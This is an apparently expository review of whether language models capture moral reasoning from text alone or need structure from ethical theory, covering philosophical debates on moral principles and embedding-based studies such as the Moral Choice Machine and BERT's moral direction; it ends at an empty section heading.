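# Moral reasoning in language models: structure learned from text and structure taken from ethical theory

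## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. To do this, it turns words, sentences and whole situations into lists of numbers, and moral distinctions show up in the patterns among those lists. Some researchers think the structure a model learns from text is enough to represent moral reasoning, including the variety of values that people bring to it. Others think people must add structure, such as categories from moral psychology or principles from ethical theory, before a model can represent why an act is right as well as whether it is.

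People can approve of withholding information for different reasons. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) mentions three: it may minimise harm, uphold an institution's rules or protect someone vulnerable. Suppose a man phones a hospital to ask which ward his adult daughter is on, and the receptionist won't say. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might approve because a visit would upset the daughter more than it would comfort the father. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rules, might approve because the hospital has promised its patients confidentiality. A care ethicist, who starts from relationships and dependence, might approve because this patient is frightened and relies on the staff.

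If a model stores the case only as "acceptable", it loses the reasons for the verdict, which matter when the details change. If a visit would do the daughter good, the consequentialist no longer has a reason for silence, but the hospital's promise still stands. If the hospital never made a promise and has no rule, the deontologist needs another reason for silence, while the consequentialist's still applies. To tell the reasons apart, a model has to represent the likely outcome, the rule in force and the relation between the people involved. It also has to represent which of these the approval depends on, which is harder because all of them may be present in the same story.

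### Theories of right action and descriptions of moral judgement

An ethical theory is an account of what makes acts right. Act consequentialism holds that rightness depends only on consequences. *Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the classic version, in which an act is right if and only if the total good it produces, minus the total bad, is greater than for any other act the agent could have done. On this view, breaking a promise is wrong because of its effects on other people, and having promised does not in itself count against breaking it.

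Deontologists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, on the most familiar deontological views, a choice is right because it conforms to a moral norm, and some choices stay forbidden however good their effects. In the standard example, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for the organs. If nothing else of importance follows, simple consequentialism requires the killing and deontology forbids it. Under deontology, the surgeon also may not kill someone to prevent several other killings, because each agent's duty is to obey the norm, not to maximise how often people obey it.

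Virtue ethics starts from character. Consequentialists can also talk about virtues, as traits that tend to have good results, and deontologists can describe them as the traits of people who reliably do their duty. Virtue ethicists refuse to define virtue through anything more basic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003). They would say that helping someone in need is right because it is charitable or benevolent. According to the same entry, any plausible ethical theory addresses consequences, rules and virtues. This makes it harder to detect theories in text. A passage full of the word "harm" need not be consequentialist, and a passage about duty may come from a consequentialist explaining why duties are useful.

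Care ethics fits awkwardly into this scheme. It finds moral significance in relationships and dependence, and philosophers dispute whether it is a kind of virtue ethics with care as the central virtue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* reports that Virginia Held and Eva Feder Kittay, two leading care ethicists, prefer to call care a practice and a value, partly because talk of virtue hides that caring is work. Aijaz and colleagues class care ethics as a form of virtue ethics, one of 15 "subtheories" under the three main theories. That choice is defensible, but in the hospital case it would classify the care ethicist's reason as a virtue ethicist's.

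Many studies of language models use a different vocabulary, taken from psychology. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, describes the concerns behind people's moral judgments. It does not address which judgments are correct. The usual foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity), and some versions add liberty. "Care" has a different meaning in each vocabulary. The care foundation is a sensitivity to suffering and harm, whereas care ethics is a theory about what people owe one another within relationships.

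Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often conflate the two vocabularies. They point out that caring about harm is compatible with very different prescriptions. A utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone affected, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means regardless of the total, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate agent would do. Fairness has the same problem, since equal shares and shares proportional to contribution both count as fair but can give opposite answers about who gets what.

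They also define the two problems formally. Their value problem is to predict P(j | q, π), the probability of each judgement j when a population π answers a moral question q. Their norm problem is to take a question q and an ethical theory T and produce a judgement, with a justification that validly derives the judgement from T's principles and the morally relevant features of the case. A model could solve either problem without solving the other. It might correctly predict that four people in five would back the receptionist but be unable to derive that verdict from any principle, or it might give a sound Kantian argument for a conclusion that most people reject.

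### Texts as lists of numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence or a whole case. The simplest kind has one slot for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own slot and 0 everywhere else. Krishna (2026) points out in a University of Washington lecture that these lists show no similarity between "motel" and "hotel", so a search for a Seattle motel misses pages about Seattle hotels. Learned embeddings fix this by giving similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts, and the same idea extends to sentences.

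Researchers usually measure how alike two embeddings are by cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which the lists point:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b, the dot product, means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "She kept the diagnosis from him" has the embedding a = (3, 4), "She didn't tell him what the doctor found" has b = (4, 3), and "The train leaves at noon" has c = (4, −3). Each has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. For a and b the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For a and c it is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the two lists lie at right angles. The cosine is 1 for lists that point the same way and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. The formula divides by the lengths because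 the dot product tends to be larger for longer lists, as Singh (2024) notes in *Natural Language Processing*. Doubling b to (8, 6) doubles its dot product with a to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96.

A similarity score combines every way two texts can be alike into one number. "Keeping it from him was kind" and "Keeping it from him was cruel" share their topic, grammar and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may well be close even though the judgements are opposite. Researchers therefore also look for directions in the embedding space along which texts differ in one respect but stay similar in most others.

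The numbers can also come from inside a language model instead of from a finished embedding. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The layers add information from other tokens to this list, so the hidden state at the last word of a story can carry information about the whole story. A token's hidden state differs from layer to layer, and a distinction that is easy to find at one layer may be hard to find at another.

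One common way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) average the model's hidden states at the last token of each scenario about one moral foundation, then subtract the same average for a contrasting set of scenarios. The difference points from the contrasting set towards the foundation.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to decide, say, whether a text is about fairness. If it does well on new texts, the information can be read from the hidden states, though the model may not use it.

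A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states while it generates text. If the hidden state is (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), adding five times the direction gives (5, 5), and the model continues from that new state. If the text then changes in a predictable way, that is evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, which is evidence a probe cannot provide.

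### What people can add

Latent semantic structure is the pattern of similarities and directions that a model learns from text without anyone telling it about moral categories. Explicit normative structure is the moral categories, theories or principles that people supply, by any method.

People can add structure from ethical theory during training by labelling texts. An annotator marks one sentence as being about loyalty and another as being about care, and training adjusts the model so that texts with the same label have similar embeddings. People can also attach further inputs without changing the text. Aijaz and colleagues give each case three scores, for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, which add up to 1, along with features such as how severe the outcome was and which principles the act upheld. A classifier then uses these inputs together with the text's embedding.

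Users give instructions later, when the model is finished. A user might tell it to judge the receptionist as a utilitarian would, or paste in a policy that ranks confidentiality above family ties. Neither changes the model permanently. Symbolic rules are the furthest from learned structure. A programmer writes a principle in a formal language, such as that disclosing a patient's location without consent breaches confidentiality, and a program derives the verdict from that principle and a description of the case.

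Success with one of these does not imply success with the others. If a classifier improves when it receives theory scores, those scores carried information it had not extracted from the embedding, though a larger model might have extracted it from the same text. If a model gives a good Kantian answer on request, it may already have represented Kantian ethics and needed only the prompt, or it may be following the user's wording.

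Researchers also use labels to study models without changing them. Yu and colleagues need scenarios with known foundations to compute their directions, and anyone who trains a probe needs labelled examples too. In such work, labels help researchers find structure in the model without adding any, but they also limit what researchers can find. A probe trained on five foundation labels will sort texts into those five, whether or not the model itself is organised that way.

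### From detecting a moral issue to reasoning about it

"Representing moral reasoning" can mean several abilities of increasing difficulty. A model may detect that a text involves a moral matter, and so distinguish the father's phone call from a call about visiting hours. It may name the value or theory involved. It may reach a verdict on what the receptionist did, and it may reach that verdict for the reason it gives. Each study tests only some of these abilities, and passing a test of one is weak evidence that a model has the next.

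*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) separates detection from naming in this way, moving from the contrast between moral and neutral text to directions for particular moral frameworks. Both are questions about what a model represents, regardless of what it says. Most other work has studied models' answers. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and all but one tested verdicts. Thirty-three asked the model to justify its verdict, but none investigated whether the verdict actually rested on that justification.

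Researchers can test the parts of a verdict separately. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) distinguish picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching moral reasons to them, combining these into a judgement, and noticing when information is missing. For example, a receptionist who doesn't know whether the daughter wants to see her father should perhaps ask her first.

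Reaching a verdict for the stated reason is the hardest ability to establish, and it's an old concern in ethics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who deals honestly only from fear of being caught is not acting as an honest person does, though an observer may see no difference. Haas and colleagues proposed a similar distinction for language models in 2026, between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up this distinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through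 Argumentation Analysis* (2026), current methods for looking inside a model can trace some causal links between internal representations in smaller models, but cannot confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important considerations.

### The two positions

Yu and colleagues hold that a pluralist moral structure, with several distinct concerns rather than a single scale of harm, can emerge from the statistical regularities of language alone. They expect this because people use language to teach, enforce and revise their moral norms. A model that learns from enough of that language might recover the distinctions its writers were drawing, without anyone having to name them.

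Aijaz and colleagues hold that a model needs structure from ethical theory as well. In their view, a model cannot infer why an act is right from its closeness in meaning to a familiar case, because people may defend two such cases on different principles. They criticise an earlier system for relying on "latent semantic structure only" and doubt that values or moral principles can substitute for the established theories.

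Yu and colleagues use "pluralism" to mean a plurality of moral foundations, while Aijaz and colleagues use it to mean a plurality of ethical theories, so their positions conflict less directly than they seem to. A model could separate care from authority well and still not separate the deontologist's reason for the receptionist's silence from the consequentialist's. The claim that theory must be added would be seriously weakened if models not taught the theories could still separate them in cases where the choice of words doesn't give the answer away. The claim that language is enough would be weakened if the separation between foundations disappeared in such cases.

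## Whether moral judgement needs stated principles: the philosophical arguments

Moral generalists think that moral judgement depends on principles, such as "keep your promises" or "do whatever produces the most happiness". Moral particularists think that a competent person judges each case by its own details, and that principles are at best reminders of how earlier cases went. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces part of the motivation for particularism to the fact that brilliant philosophers have always looked for principles that would codify morality, but no principle has won wide agreement.

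The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of principle. Standards explain why acts are right or wrong, and guides help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success in the stock market consists in, but it is useless as advice, and "have a diversified portfolio" is a better guide for an investor. Utilitarians usually treat the principle of utility as a standard and expect people to rely on common-sense maxims when making decisions. A generalist can therefore hold that a principle determines what is right and that people who judge well never think of it.

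### A reason that changes direction

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, defends holism, the view that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. He rejects an assumption he calls atomism, that if a feature is a reason for an act in one case, it is a reason for that act in every case where the feature occurs.

In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark would be funny is a reason to make it at a dinner with friends. During a minute's silence at a funeral, the same remark would be just as funny, but that would be a reason not to make it, because people would laugh. The funnier the remark, the worse it would be to make it there. This doesn't fit well with the atomist reply that funniness still counts in the remark's favour but respect for the mourners matters more. If that were right, a funnier remark would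 come closer to being worth making.

W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, was a generalist about which features count but a particularist about what to do overall. He listed prima facie duties, such as gratitude, which always count in an act's favour but can be outweighed by a conflicting duty. If, in the hospital example, the daughter is unconscious and only her father knows which drugs she is allergic to, then on Ross's view the promise of confidentiality still counts in favour of silence and the duty to prevent harm counts in favour of speaking. The receptionist has no exceptionless formula for deciding which duty wins. Dancy doubts that even the features on Ross's list always count. For example, a promise extracted by threats may give no reason at all to keep it.

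Generalists reply that such cases refute only a badly stated principle. They would say instead that being funny counts in a remark's favour unless laughter would hurt people or spoil something that matters to them. A joke at a funeral falls under the exception, so the corrected principle gives the right answer in both cases. Likewise, a promise counts unless someone obtained it by threats or deceit. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, defends such principles as long as they are "surveyable", meaning short and simple enough for a person to reason with. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he argues that they help explain how people see one case as more or less like another.

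Generalists can accept holism. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the act is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. The force of the reason varies with context, but a principle can specify how. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principle that happened to fit all reasons would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, then the principle that pleasures without malice are good holds because of what goodness is, not by accident.

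The reply shows that holism doesn't entail particularism, but it doesn't show that the number of exceptions is finite, which is the real disagreement. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that it must be. They say wise people reliably judge cases unlike any they have met, which would be impossible unless only a finite number of considerations could serve as reasons and only a finite number of conditions could alter those reasons. Mark Schroeder objects that people gain knowledge in other fields without principles, and that McKeever and Ridge assume more wisdom than anyone has.

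### Rules nobody can write down and rules nobody knows about

McDowell (1979) gives different grounds in *Virtue and Reason* for thinking that no code could capture a moral outlook. He starts from a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. This person need not have the concept of kindness and may think only that this is "the thing to do". An observer with more theory may later sort the acts into kind ones and fair ones. McDowell also denies that a virtuous person weighs reasons as Ross's account suggests. A coward might see danger as a strong reason to run away, and a merely self-controlled person might see it as a reason that duty outweighs, but a courageous person does not see it as a reason at all in that situation.

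McDowell thinks no one could write down what such a person knows. He argues that however subtle the code, its author would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong, even though they hadn't changed their mind about anything. He thinks people find this hard to accept because they assume that judging consistently means following a formula.

McDowell challenges that assumption with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to add 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and sees nothing odd. The answers up to 1000 fitted both "add 2" and whatever the pupil was doing. So no run of correct answers can show that a mental mechanism for adding 2 produced them, and assuming such a mechanism gives us no more reason to expect the next pupil to write 1002. We expect it because people share a sense of which things are similar.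 If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, moral judgement is not defective for depending on it too.

In McDowell's positive account, moral judgement depends mostly on noticing. Someone who cares about a friend, and sees that the friend is in trouble and open to comfort, may miss a pleasant party to talk to them. If the same person had also promised the host to come, they would act on whichever fact struck them as salient, the friend's trouble or the promise. McDowell denies that anyone could rank such concerns in advance for every situation.

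The example of adding 2 applies wherever people use concepts, so it proves less about ethics than it may seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Kantians would have no reason to worry if Kant's categorical imperative turned out to have the same standing as a basic rule of logic. The example removes one reason for expecting a moral code to exist, but to show that there is none, McDowell still relies on the observation that exceptions keep turning up.

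John Mikhail, a legal scholar, also starts from the fact that people judge well without stating rules, but he concludes that they follow rules unconsciously. He models moral judgement on Noam Chomsky's account of language, in which speakers apply grammatical rules they have never heard of. Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and most refuse to push a man in front of it to save the same five, yet few can explain the difference. Mikhail argues that they are applying a prohibition on intentional battery and a rule that separates harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Generalists use the comparison with grammar to make a more modest point, that simply seeing what to do is no evidence against moral rules, since speakers can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar has rules.

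McDowell and Mikhail also differ over how children learn. A child hears verdicts on a few cases, with some talk about why, and then judges new ones. McDowell thinks that extracting a universal formula from so little would take a leap of divination. Mikhail agrees that the evidence is thin and infers that part of the moral grammar is innate. McDowell instead thinks that instruction changes which similarities the child notices, against a background of human nature and a shared way of life. Mikhail's account is easier to test, because researchers can write down the unconscious rules and check them against people's judgements of new cases.

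### Moral knowledge as a space of prototypes

In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998), Paul Churchland proposes a mechanism by which a brain could judge without formulas. His model is a small neural network that learned from photographs to tell faces from other things, men from women, and a handful of named people from one another. Each photograph produces a pattern of activity across the network's middle layer, which corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in that layer. Training divides this space into regions, with a "hot spot" for each named person.

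Churchland suggests that the brain has a similar space for conduct. It would separate morally significant acts from the rest, then bad acts from praiseworthy ones, then lying from cheating, betraying, stealing and so on. On this view, a person sees an act as a betrayal when their neural activity lands near a prototype of betrayal learned from examples. A situation that lands near two prototypes is a moral conflict, as when someone wonders whether to tell a friend about a trivial but hurtful slur. Moral argument consists largely of drawing attention to some features of a case until the other person's neural activity moves towards a different prototype. In the abortion debate, for example, one side speaks of a clutch of cells and the other of a miniature person.

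In a later paper, *Rules*, Churchland also argues that no living creature could search a vast stock of rules for the relevant ones and apply them in time to act. This counts against the idea that people consult rules one by one. It is a weaker objection to Mikhail's moral grammar, since speakers apply the rules of grammar quickly enough.

The moral space itself was a conjecture, based on an analogy with the space for faces. If arguing means moving another person's neural activity towards a different prototype, the account also fails to distinguish a good argument from a merely effective one. Much of the reason people want principles is to tell the two apart.

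### Guarini's networks

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged particularists to explain how anyone learns the difference between right and wrong if no principle marks it. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how. Guarini (2006) built small networks to explore this idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*.

Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an experiment in which Guarini trained a network on 22 cases, each labelled with a verdict. For example, Jack killing Jill was labelled permissible if innocent people survived as a result, but not permissible if Jack made a lot of money. According to Wallach, the network was then "relatively good" at classifying 38 further cases. It was also sensitive to the choice of training cases, and could learn a bias for or against one sex unless Jack and Jill appeared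 in exactly matching roles.

The design is clearest in a later version that Guarini calls the Moral Case Classifier. It represents each agent (Jack or Jill), each action (killing or allowing to die), and each of six motives and eight consequences with a separate list of numbers. The network takes in a case one phrase at a time, copying the values of its 24 hidden units after each phrase and feeding them back in with the next, which gives it a working memory of the case so far. It is given no moral rules, and training pushes its single output towards 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones.

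Guarini concluded in 2006 that non-trivial classification might be possible without principles but that reclassification, which means revising a verdict after comparing cases, was "more problematic". In an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson that Guarini uses in later work, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he has the use of your kidneys for nine months. You might think that you may disconnect yourself but that abortion after rape is wrong. Thomson points out that in both cases someone has made one life depend on another by force. You would then have to change one of your verdicts or name a difference that matters, for instance that disconnecting yourself lets someone die whereas abortion kills. You would also have to ask whether that difference matters in other cases, which looks very much like consulting a principle. Guarini's network could not do this, and Wallach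 reports that it could neither deduce a principle nor give a rationale for its verdicts. Guarini thought this a serious lack, because an agent that can't question its early training depends on its designer having chosen every training case perfectly.

The experiment gives particularists only modest support. Guarini had picked out the features that matter and given each its own input, so the experiment didn't test the ability to notice them, which McDowell puts at the centre of moral skill. The network's failure to give reasons is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because its only output was a number on a scale from impermissible to permissible, and it couldn't have given a rationale whatever it had learned.

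The later network, which had 59 training cases and 267 test cases, shows more clearly what such a system learns. It classified all 37 cases of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, and all 37 cases of allowing someone to die for the same purpose as permissible. Guarini then tested the features separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible, though it had never trained on such a case. When the action was left blank and the consequence was freedom from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. Guarini infers that in this network killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts for it, much as they would on Ross's view.

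In the network's hidden layer, one case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, by a distance measure that accounts for each group's spread, yet the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini argues that freedom from the burden outweighs the killing in the hidden layer and that the weights leading to the output reverse this. A holist could say instead that killing-to-escape-a-burden counts as an indivisible whole. Guarini replies that this would not explain why adding a killing reliably moves a case towards the impermissible end of the space and adding freedom from a burden moves it back. That reply seems right for this network, but people supplied the verdicts it was trained on, and if they had Rossian standards in mind, the network may simply have recovered those standards.

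### Conforming to a principle, encoding it and using it

A system conforms to a principle if its verdicts are the ones the principle requires. It encodes the principle if some internal state corresponds to the principle or to the features the principle involves. It uses the principle as a reason if it reaches a verdict because the principle supports that verdict, and would reconsider a verdict that conflicted with the principle.

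A receptionist who doesn't know which ward the daughter is on keeps her location private, and so conforms to the rule of confidentiality by accident. A colleague who knows the ward and has memorised the rule, but stays silent out of dislike for the father, both conforms to the rule and encodes it. Only someone who stays silent because the hospital promised its patients confidentiality uses the rule. The father hears the same answer from all three. In a similar case from McDowell, a pupil correctly continues a number series with 1002, 1004 but feels that habit has taken over from reason.

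Guarini's networks mostly conform to the standards behind their training verdicts, and the later one arguably encodes some of them, but the networks don't use these standards. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) describes the space as structured by implicit reasons but says that the network alone cannot represent reasons explicitly or offer them to itself or anyone else. Yet what the network has learned about killing affects its output, so an internal state can influence a verdict without being the system's reason for it.

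The claim that a model needs explicit structure could therefore mean that a model won't conform to moral principles unless someone states them for it. Guarini's first network is evidence against that, at least for cases built from a few ready-made phrases. The claim could also mean that a model must encode principles. That may well be true, but a model can learn these encodings from examples, and they may not correspond to anything a person could write down or follow. Guarini allows that a computer might make good use of a rule a thousand volumes long.

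The claim that moral judgement needs stated principles is most plausible when it is about using principles as reasons, because comparing cases and revising verdicts seem to require principles short enough to state. Even then, it doesn't follow that people must add those principles through labels, input features or rules. Unlike Guarini's networks, which were trained without any moral argument, a language model learns from many texts in which people state principles, apply them and change their minds.

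## Moral directions in embeddings of ordinary text

The claim that ordinary text contains moral structure grew out of research on prejudice. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan showed that word embeddings reproduce human stereotypes, such as the idea that women are less suited to prestigious jobs. In *The Moral Choice Machine* (2019), Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues asked whether embeddings also contain the norms people use to tell right from wrong.

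### A score from two answers

Their method puts an action into a question, such as "Should I steal?", and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model from Google, to compute an embedding for it. The encoder also computes embeddings for two answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". The researchers expected the more fitting answer to lie closer to the question, so they took the difference between two cosine similarities:

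score = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

Here q is the question, a is the affirmative answer and b is the negative one. If "Should I steal?" has a cosine of 0.30 with a and 0.70 with b, its score is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. Wording affects the result, so the researchers asked ten questions about every action, including "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?", and averaged the scores. If "Is it okay to steal?" scores −0.50 and the other eight questions average −0.45, the average score for stealing is −0.45.

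To test the method, they needed verbs that clearly named things to do or not to do. They took about 20,000 verbs from a separate set of word embeddings, trained on news articles, and measured how much closer each verb lay to a list of pleasant words than to a list of unpleasant ones. They kept the 50 verbs at each end as "dos" and "don'ts". The question method separated the two groups, with the "dos" averaging −0.007 and the "don'ts" −0.369. "Smile" had the highest score, 0.348, and "harm" had one of the lowest, −0.730. The correlation between the two methods was 0.73, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 is no linear relation.

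That figure compares one set of embeddings with another, without any human judgements of the actions. The lists of pleasant and unpleasant words also included "vacation" and "cancer", so the verbs' scores reflect more than morality. "Brunch" was among the ten highest-scoring verbs, and "rot" scored lower than "murder".

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper with the same title, tested phrases as well as single verbs. "Kill time" scored positive and "kill people" negative. Scoring the verb alone could not have separated the two. Comparisons between unrelated actions went less well. Eating animal products scored below killing people, and torturing prisoners appeared among the things to do.

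### One direction from "do" to "don't"

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in missing words, mostly in books and Wikipedia articles. Sentence-BERT is a version trained further to make its sentence embeddings easier to compare. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) replaced the older encoder with Sentence-BERT, and the correlation with the word-based scores rose from 0.73 to 0.88. They concluded that a model that represents language better also represents moral norms better.

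They also proposed a method that doesn't need the two answers. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of next-greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Suppose the embeddings of "smile", "help", "steal" and "kill" are (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). These points vary far more horizontally than vertically, so the first component is the horizontal axis. It accounts for 64/68, or 94%, of the variance, and each action's score is its first coordinate. A person still has to say which end of the axis is good, because the analysis uses no labels.

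The fullest version of this work is Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They chose 64 verbs, some positive ("thank"), some negative ("murder") and some neutral ("travel"), put each into the ten questions and averaged the embeddings. The first component accounted for 25.64% of the variance, and they called it the moral direction. The score of any new phrase is then the dot product of its embedding u with the direction m:

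score = u · m

They rescaled the scores so that "kill people", the most negative phrase, came to −1.

This time they compared the scores with people's answers to 117 yes-or-no questions they had written. Most of the questions gave some context, such as "Should I kill time?". Twenty-nine volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 people recruited online in ten countries answered them. An action's human score was 1 if everyone said yes and −1 if everyone said no. The model's scores correlated at 0.78 with the Darmstadt answers and 0.79 with the online ones, so they account for about 60% of the variation in each. In 84% of 966 pairs of similar statements, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, the more acceptable statement also scored higher along the direction.

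The researchers also used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, by removing candidate words that would lower the text's score below a threshold. With toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 29% at the strictest setting.

To test whether the moral direction appeared only because they had picked moral verbs, the researchers drew three random sets of 64 from the thousand most common English verbs. Two of the resulting directions still correlated with the human scores (0.64 and 0.60), but the third did not (−0.01). So approval is often a prominent way in which ordinary verbs differ, but finding it reliably required a deliberate choice of verbs. With a fresh set of "dos" and "don'ts", the scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the original ones.

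Schramowski and colleagues also tested the second and third components, which had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.03 and −0.01), and took this as support for a single moral direction. But the human scores measured only approval. A component that separated acts of loyalty from acts of care, with approved and disapproved examples of each, could be about morality yet uncorrelated with approval, so this test could not have identified it as a second moral dimension.

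The phrase "text alone" also needs some qualification. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure without Sentence-BERT's extra training, averaging the embeddings of each sentence's tokens instead. For English, the correlation with the human scores was −0.13 for an English-only model and −0.30 for the multilingual model XLM-R. Both reached 0.86 after training on pairs of sentences that people had labelled according to whether one follows from or contradicts the other. A few models did well without this training, including a Chinese one at 0.70. The moral content probably did come from text, since the labels had nothing to do with moral categories, but most of these models needed the labels before a simple method could recover it.

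### The shape of GPT embeddings

*Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023) used a newer OpenAI model instead of BERT. The model, which Fitz describes as based on GPT-3.5, represents each sentence by 1,536 numbers. The study used topology, the mathematics of how the parts of a shape connect.

Fitz started with a direction for fairness, following *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness* (Izzidien and Stillwell, 2021), which drew the main factors in people's fairness judgements from social psychology. The direction is the sum of five differences between embeddings. One is the embedding of "it was beneficial" minus that of "it was harmful". The other four contrast responsibility with irresponsibility, joy with sadness, reward with punishment, and benefit to society with its absence.

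Fitz then scored a collection of sentences, half describing fair acts and half unfair ones, by their position along this direction. Fitz divided the range of scores into overlapping intervals and, within each interval, grouped sentences whose full embeddings were similar. In the resulting graph, each group is a dot, and a line joins two dots if their groups share a sentence. The graph had a fair part and an unfair part, which met only at one group of morally ambiguous sentences. Fitz concluded that GPT models develop a moral dimension and an understanding of fairness during training.

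The match with human labels is evidence that the embeddings contain information about fairness. The shape of the graph adds less evidence than it seems to. Two dots can share a sentence only if their intervals overlap, so the method could never have joined a very fair sentence directly to a very unfair one. A collection with few borderline sentences would also tend to make the middle of the graph sparse. Fitz did not test with the same analysis whether an unrelated direction, such as one from formal to casual language, would also split the sentences in two.

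Fitz tested only fairness and summed its five components into one number, so the study didn't find more than one moral dimension, although its title uses the plural. It didn't test whether care, loyalty or authority had directions of their own.

### What a single score leaves out

In the 2021 results, "stealing money", "eating humans" and "having a gun to defend myself" all scored −0.7. People who object to these acts would give very different reasons, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The papers describe their scores as capturing deontological ethics because they rate acts rather than consequences. But a consequentialist would also answer "no" to "Should I murder people?", so agreement with that answer isn't evidence that the scores capture either theory.

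The score loses the reasons because it measures only an embedding's component along the moral direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0). The embedding might be (0.4, 0.8) for a receptionist who stays silent because the hospital promised confidentiality, and (0.4, −0.8) for one who stays silent because a visit would upset the daughter. Both score 0.4, since the reasons differ only in the second number, which the score leaves out. The embedding may therefore still contain a difference that is missing from the score.

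Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) make a related pluralist objection in *Morality is Non-Binary*. In a debate about immigration, one person may care most about equal opportunity and another about preserving the group's identity. Their verdicts depend on how they rank fairness and loyalty, and a scale from right to wrong cannot represent that ranking. Park and colleagues accept that embeddings contain a direction from "do" to "don't", but they doubt that the separate values are as easy to find.

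A second weakness is that single words can dominate the score. In an example from the 2020 paper, "harm people" scored −0.058, one of the lowest values on the scale it used. "Harm good people" scored higher, at −0.035, and a version with seven flattering adjectives, from "good" to "funny", had a positive score of 0.019, even though the victims' good qualities don't make the harm any better.

Hämmerl and colleagues found similar errors in film subtitles. An English model gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because of the words "like you". The multilingual model gave the German for "pure poison" 0.65, perhaps because the German word for poison is "Gift". These examples come from the sentence pairs on which models disagreed most, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Negation also caused trouble, so the researchers had to remove "not" and "never" from some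 statements in a standard questionnaire on moral foundations and reverse the scores before giving it to the models.

Schramowski and colleagues, who developed the method, acknowledged in 2021 that BERT sometimes mishandles negation. They said that their results do not show an understanding of morality and that nobody should take advice from the scores. They also proposed combining language models with formal systems for moral reasoning. Three of them, Schramowski, Constantin Rothkopf and Kristian Kersting, later joined Hämmerl in calling a single axis "a simplistic model of morality".

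### Whose approval the score reflects

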